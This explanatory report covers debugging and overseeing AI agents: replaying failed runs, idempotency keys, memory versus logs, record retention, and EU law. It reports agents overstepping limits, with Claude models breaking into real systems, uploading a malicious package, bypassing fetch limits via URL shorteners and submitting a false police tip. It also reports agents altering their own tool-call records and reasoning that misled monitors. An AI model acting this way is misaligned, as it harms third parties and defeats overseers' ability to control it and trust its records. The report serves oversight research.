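Later in 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict* improved on this by having the model infer a hidden cause, propose a correction, and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. Accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure rose from 12% to 29% on logs from hand-built systems and from 17% to 47% on those from automatically generated ones. At 29%, a developer who trusted the answer would look at the wrong step about seven times out of ten. These results come from 2025 models, and current ones may do considerably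 better.

Some failures also have no single decisive step. In the team example from the previous section, the program can be repaired by undoing either agent B's correction or agent C's extra second. B acted first, but B did what the user wanted. To blame C, the annotator has to decide that C should have looked for the cause of the fault before working around it, and the outcome of the run isn't enough to decide that.

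The cause may also lie outside the agents' steps. A model that read a Claude Code transcript from early April might have picked out the turn where the agent undid its own work. The damage appeared in that turn, but the cause was a setting in the request, which the transcript may not have included.

### Replaying a failed run

A proposed cause is more convincing if changing it makes the failure disappear. Testing this requires rerunning part of the session, and there are several ways to do that.

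The simplest way to replay a failed run is to feed the harness the recorded model outputs and tool results in their original order, without calling the model. This replay is exactly repeatable and shows how the harness handled those outputs and results, for instance whether it dropped a message during compaction. It can't show what the model would have done with a different input.

To test an explanation, the investigator changes the saved input of one call and sends it to the model again. In the repair example, one set of calls would use the summary as it was and another would use the summary with the ban added. If the agent edits the test file in most of the first set and none of the second, the missing ban is a good explanation. This test needs the full input, which is one more reason to record it.

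A single repetition proves little because a model's outputs are partly random. Setting the same seed, the number that starts the random process, makes the same output more likely but doesn't guarantee it, according to OpenTelemetry's description of the seed field. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, ten repetitions will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a developer who makes a change and then sees ten clean runs can't conclude that the change worked. Without any improvement, the chance of seeing only clean runs first falls below 5% at 29 runs.

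Replaying a whole run is harder because each turn gives the model another chance to act differently. If it has a 95% chance of choosing the same action at each turn, it has only a 36% chance of repeating 20 turns exactly. Once it chooses a different command, the recording has no result to return, so the replay needs a working environment. By then a colleague may have edited the files or a website may have changed. Even an exact copy of the repository isn't always enough. For example, a test of whether a token is valid at the moment it expires depends on the clock, so the replay may also have to set the time.

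The model and the harness may also have changed. A provider can withdraw an old model, and the model's name alone doesn't identify the system that ran. In the Claude Code episode, the harness changed while the models' weights stayed the same. The clearing bug also depended on the session being idle for an hour, so a replay that sent the same messages one after another would not have reproduced it.

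### Restarting without paying twice

After a failure, the user usually wants to know why it happened and to have the agent continue. The harness can resume from a checkpoint, but this doesn't undo payments or messages the agent has already sent.

Suppose an agent has to pay a $500 invoice. It sends the request, the payment service transfers the money, and the harness crashes before it saves the confirmation. In the restored history, the invoice is still unpaid, so the agent pays it again. Saving "paid" before sending the request doesn't solve the problem, because if the harness crashes after saving but before sending, the agent never pays.

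The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique identifier for the intended action. The harness creates and saves the key before it sends the request, and the payment service keeps a list of the keys it has handled. If a request arrives with a key on the list, the service returns the original confirmation without making another payment.

| When the harness crashes | Restored agent without a key | Restored agent with a key |
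|---|---|---|
| Before it sends the request | Pays once | Pays once |
| After the payment, before it saves the confirmation | Pays twice | Receives the first confirmation |
| After it saves the confirmation | Doesn't pay again | Doesn't pay again |

The last row holds only if the agent resumes from the latest checkpoint. If the user restores a checkpoint from before the payment, perhaps to undo a mistake in a file, the saved confirmation disappears too, and an agent without a key may pay a second time. The harness should therefore keep the keys and a list of outside actions in a log that a restore doesn't rewind.

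Language models make it harder to choose the key. An ordinary program that restarts runs the same code and can send the same request again. A restored model writes a new tool call, which may be worded differently and will have a new call number. The Model Context Protocol also requires a new number when the software resends a request after a broken connection. If the harness derived the key from either number, the service would treat the repeat as a new payment. The key should identify what the user wants done, such as "pay invoice 1042". It must also change when the user wants a second payment, so the harness can't derive it from the amount and recipient alone.

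The service has to support idempotency keys and store them for long enough. If it deletes them after a day, an agent restored after a weekend can still pay twice. Many actions have no such protection. Before resending an email, a restored agent can look for the message in the sent folder. Searching by recipient and date is safer than searching for the exact text, which may miss the message because the model has probably worded the new version differently. If the agent still can't tell whether the message went out, it should ask the user.

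## What overseers can see, and how long records should be kept

What an agent remembers and what its overseers record are separate choices. A harness can discard the agent's context at the end of every session and still send each event to permanent storage. It can also let an agent keep notes for years while nobody logs what the agent does. A good reason to limit an agent's memory may therefore not justify limiting the logs of its actions.

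### Four combinations

| | Overseers keep a log | Overseers keep no log |
|---|---|---|
| Memory ends with the session | People can reconstruct what happened, although the agent can't. The log may go unread, and private data builds up in it. | Only changes to the environment remain. A failure may go unnoticed, and nobody can explain it later. |
| Memory persists | People can trace a stored entry to the session it came from. Private data builds up in two places, and a deletion has to reach both. | The agent's behaviour can change from month to month for reasons nobody can trace. |

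An agent can move from one combination to another without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a company deletes transcripts after 30 days but lets its agent keep notes indefinitely. In the repair example, the agent would still have its note on day 31 that the user doesn't want the test files changed, but the message it was based on would be gone, so nobody could check whether the user meant one repair or all of them. The company could avoid this by keeping the source of each note for as long as the note.

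Some customers choose to have no log at the provider. Under Anthropic's "Zero Data Retention" arrangement, the company doesn't store a customer's inputs and outputs after it returns the reply. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lists the basic version of the page-reading tool as eligible. A newer version, in which the model writes code to filter a page before reading it, is not eligible by default. Even with the basic version, the website may keep whatever the agent put in the address it requested, and this could be the only remaining record of the visit.

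*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides oversight into auditing, monitoring and investigating. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces the report, explains that auditors look for worrying tendencies before deployment, while investigations follow an incident. The three jobs require different records. An investigator needs stored history, and a live monitor needs events as they happen. An auditor needs to know what the deployed agent will have in its memory, which a transcript of a test on a new agent can't show.

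### The case for letting the agent forget

If an agent's memory ends with the session, a mistaken lesson can't carry over to later sessions, and a planted instruction has to reach the agent again to have any further effect.

This protection covers only the agent's own memory. A new session can read the same malicious web page or a file that the previous session damaged. The OpenAI agents with the message board kept their plans where resets did not erase them.

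Wiping a model's memory after each session can't prevent harm done during the session, and a single session can be long enough for serious harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The incidents involved seven runs, in each of which one model instance worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

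The assessment also contains some evidence in favour of fresh contexts. During a long run, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When the researchers showed its tool outputs one at a time to new instances of the same model, without the preceding context, those instances were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Something about the long run seems to have distorted how the model read its evidence, perhaps the accumulated history or the fact that the original instance had a task to finish and the new ones didn't.

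Another argument for session-bound memory is that it makes test results easier to apply to deployment. If an agent breaks a rule in none of 300 independent test sessions, its developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a clean result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The calculation assumes that deployed sessions resemble the test sessions. That assumption is easier to defend when every session starts with the same instructions and an empty memory than when memory persists and each session may depend on earlier ones.

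Even then, an agent that passes may still break the rule occasionally. One that breaks it in 0.1% of sessions has about a 74% chance of completing 300 test sessions without a violation (0.999³⁰⁰). If it ran 100,000 sessions a day, it would break the rule about 100 times daily.

### The case for letting it remember

Persistent memory makes agents more useful over long periods. All ten models did better with it in the simulated month of office work described earlier.

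Forgetting can be unsafe too, because a user may reasonably expect yesterday's ban on changing the test files to hold today.

Notes can also help overseers, who can compare yesterday's notes with today's in a few minutes, whereas the transcript of the session that produced them might take hours to read. If a new entry reads "user approves all deletions", an overseer can remove it before the next session loads it.

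But a note contains only what the agent chose to write. An agent that regards editing a test file as routine has no reason to mention the edit, and in the message-board case some agents altered the records of their own tool calls. Notes are good evidence of what an agent will take into its next session, but overseers need a log that the agent can't change if they want to know what it did in the last one.

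An agent may get much of the benefit of memory without open-ended memory. The harness could start each session with only a short file of rules and project facts that a person has approved, and treat every change to the file like a change to the program. This would probably suit a coding project with a few stable conventions, but it would suit a personal assistant less well because few people want to approve each thing their assistant learns about them.

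### Testing an agent that has a past

An evaluation that starts with an empty memory measures how an agent performs before it has stored anything. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, such a score overestimated the later performance of GPT-5.5, which ended up doing worse with a much-revised memory than with none, and underestimated that of Claude Sonnet 5, which ended up doing better.

Those figures measure ability. There is much less evidence on whether months of accumulated memory make an agent more willing to break rules. The survey by Ding and colleagues does cite research in which routine interactions gradually weakened an agent's requirement to ask for confirmation. If that happens in practice, a test on a new agent would miss it.

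Testers can't try every possible memory, since just twenty notes that may each be present or absent give 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Instead, they can copy the memory of an agent in use, run the standard tests with the copy and again with an empty memory, and compare the results. The difference is an estimate of how the memory has changed the agent's behavior so far. It is of little use for predicting behavior next month, so testers have to repeat the comparison at intervals or after a large change to the memory. The copy may also contain a user's private information, a problem that tests with invented histories avoid.

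Enforcing permissions outside the model reduces how much the tests have to cover. If the harness blocks every deletion until the user approves it, the agent can't delete anything on the strength of a note in its memory. The testers then have to show that the block works, whatever the memory contains.

Evaluations lack more than memory. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in the break-ins. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic says that building alignment evaluations that represent a system's behavior in deployment is an open research problem.

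The original tests failed because they left out a situation, which would have been a problem even for an agent with no memory. If the agent has persistent memory, testers have to think of both the situation and the history the agent brings to it.

### What a record can prove

Overseers can store but not read some kinds of memory, such as network weights, embeddings and the encrypted items that replace a compacted conversation. A saved copy lets investigators rerun the agent from the same state, but they can't search it for a forgotten rule or a planted instruction.

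Reasoning records can also be incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A log of everything a model wrote may therefore lack the step that decided its action.

Written reasoning can also mislead. When Anthropic first reported the break-ins in July, it took the models' statements that they were in a simulation largely at face value. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements alone.

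Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from chosen points with edited transcripts. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, so asking a model about its motives afterwards isn't a reliable check.

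The same reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's reasoning after a run for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors caught the other incidents in the test but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's account led them to treat the targets as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably.

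Overseers could guard against this by having one monitor judge the actions and tool outputs before a second monitor reads the explanation. The action record would still have to be complete enough to show what the agent did. In a separate set of cases, Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. A log that kept only the address the agent requested would show the shortener and not the site it led to.

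### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used the URL shorteners. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and reports that they had minimal real-world impact.

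According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. This use of the word is unrelated to persistent memory.

In some of the form submissions, Claude was wrong about how the form worked. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but that several times Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. The article also cites reporting that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and that the department processed none of them.

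The best-documented case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the company said it had forbidden logins, purchases, personal data and "anything destructive", but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

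| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip at 11:27 pm |
| July | Anthropic starts to review old test transcripts, beginning with cybersecurity tests |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip and ends the test process that produced it |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 8 October | The two meet, and officers find the tip in their records and the email in a spam folder |
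| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

Anthropic and the police each had a record of the tip for 72 days before anyone at either noticed it. Novaknown attributes the delay to the order of the review, which left tests that seemed less risky until last. Anthropic then took nine more days to tell the police, and said it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. ABC News reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

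More logging would not have helped here, since the transcript already contained the false statement. A check before the form went out could have stopped it, and so could an earlier review. The tip did little harm because the police system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

Reviewing everything is difficult at this scale. For its first report on the break-ins, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident, from January. A model's instructions are not a reliable record of its network access, because these tests told Claude it was offline. The trace should separately record the access the agent actually had.

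The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken one person about 380 years of full-time work. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But it was a search for break-ins, so it may have missed other kinds of events, such as a false statement on a public form.

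Automated reviewers also miss things. UK AISI used a monitor to count attempts at cheating in its own tests and treated the counts as lower bounds. A security alert, rather than the monitor, revealed one attempt, in which a model facing an impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

Alerts of this kind shorten the gap between an action and its discovery. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have flagged the police form, because the test allowed the model to use real websites. After the October findings, Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026),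 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, and systems that are part of regulated products. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside both groups.

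| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its name | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |

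Other EU or national law can change the six-month minimum, and both articles mention data protection law in particular.

Article 12 mostly requires that logs help people recognise risks and substantial changes to the system, and that they support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It lists particular contents, including the time of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face. For other systems, it doesn't specify whether a log must include the model's reasoning, the summaries it worked from or the memories it retrieved. An investigator who has only a list of events could be unable to explain a decision, as with the default traces in the previous section.

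Technical standards may eventually fill in these details, and companies that follow the official ones are legally presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one such standard, on quality management.

The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, these three articles don't require anyone to keep an agent's logs, though other laws or contracts may require it.

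### Privacy law and the case for deletion

Logs of an agent's work can contain medical details, private messages and passwords, often belonging to people who never used the agent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Exceptions include data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim.

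Suppose an employer in 2028 uses an agent to screen job applications. The agent rejects an applicant in March, and in June the applicant asks the employer to erase their data. The employer has a log of the screening and a note in the agent's memory that the applicant has "gaps in employment".

The employer can probably keep the log for now, because the AI Act requires it to retain logs for at least six months. That duty doesn't cover the note, which exists to help the agent with later work, so the employer would need another reason to keep it. The employer can delete the note, so that the agent no longer remembers the applicant, and still keep the log. Deleting the log early could hurt the applicant, who may need it to show that the rejection was discriminatory.

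The legal duty to log also doesn't justify keeping every detail. If the employer can reconstruct the decision without the applicant's home address, the GDPR is a reason to leave the address out.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

One way to reconcile the two demands is pseudonymisation, which the GDPR itself encourages. It means replacing names and other identifiers with codes and storing the key separately. An investigator can then follow "applicant 7301" through the log without learning who the applicant is. This works well for structured fields but less well for a CV, since a list of former employers may identify someone even without a name.

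The codes also have to be hard to guess. A common shortcut is to run an identifier through a hash function, which turns it into a string that looks random. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tries a billion a second could match a hashed number within ten seconds. Adding a secret value to the identifier before hashing prevents this as long as the value stays secret.

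Another method, called crypto-shredding, is to encrypt each person's data in the log with a separate key. To erase someone's data, the organisation destroys that key, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the order and timing of events intact. This suits append-only logs and backups that are awkward to edit. It doesn't erase summaries or embeddings that the agent made from the text before encryption, so the organisation still has to track those.

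Different records can also be kept for different lengths of time. The periods below are examples for the hiring agent, and a real employer would have to justify each one.

| Record | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's note about an applicant | Until the employer fills the post | Needed only for the task |
| Full text the model read | Six months, encrypted, with few people allowed access | Lets an investigator reconstruct a decision |
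| Times, tool names and software versions, without names | Two years | Shows when the agent's behaviour changed |
| Records of a suspected failure | Until the investigation and any legal claim end | Evidence |

The last row matters because automatic deletion continues during an investigation unless someone stops it. An employer that learns in month five of a possible failure has a few weeks to preserve the records.

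Six months may also be too short. Anthropic found the police tip after 72 days, well within that limit, but it found the January break-in only in August, more than six months later. If it had deleted transcripts after six months, the break-in would have stayed unknown. Both incidents come from a company's own tests in the United States, not from high-risk systems under EU law, but they show that a serious failure can go unnoticed in a log for months.

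How long to keep records depends partly on how soon someone reads them. An organisation that checks its logs every week can delete most of the private text much sooner than one that looks only after a complaint. It would still need some older records for failures that appear only as a pattern over many months, and for any memory entry the agent still uses.
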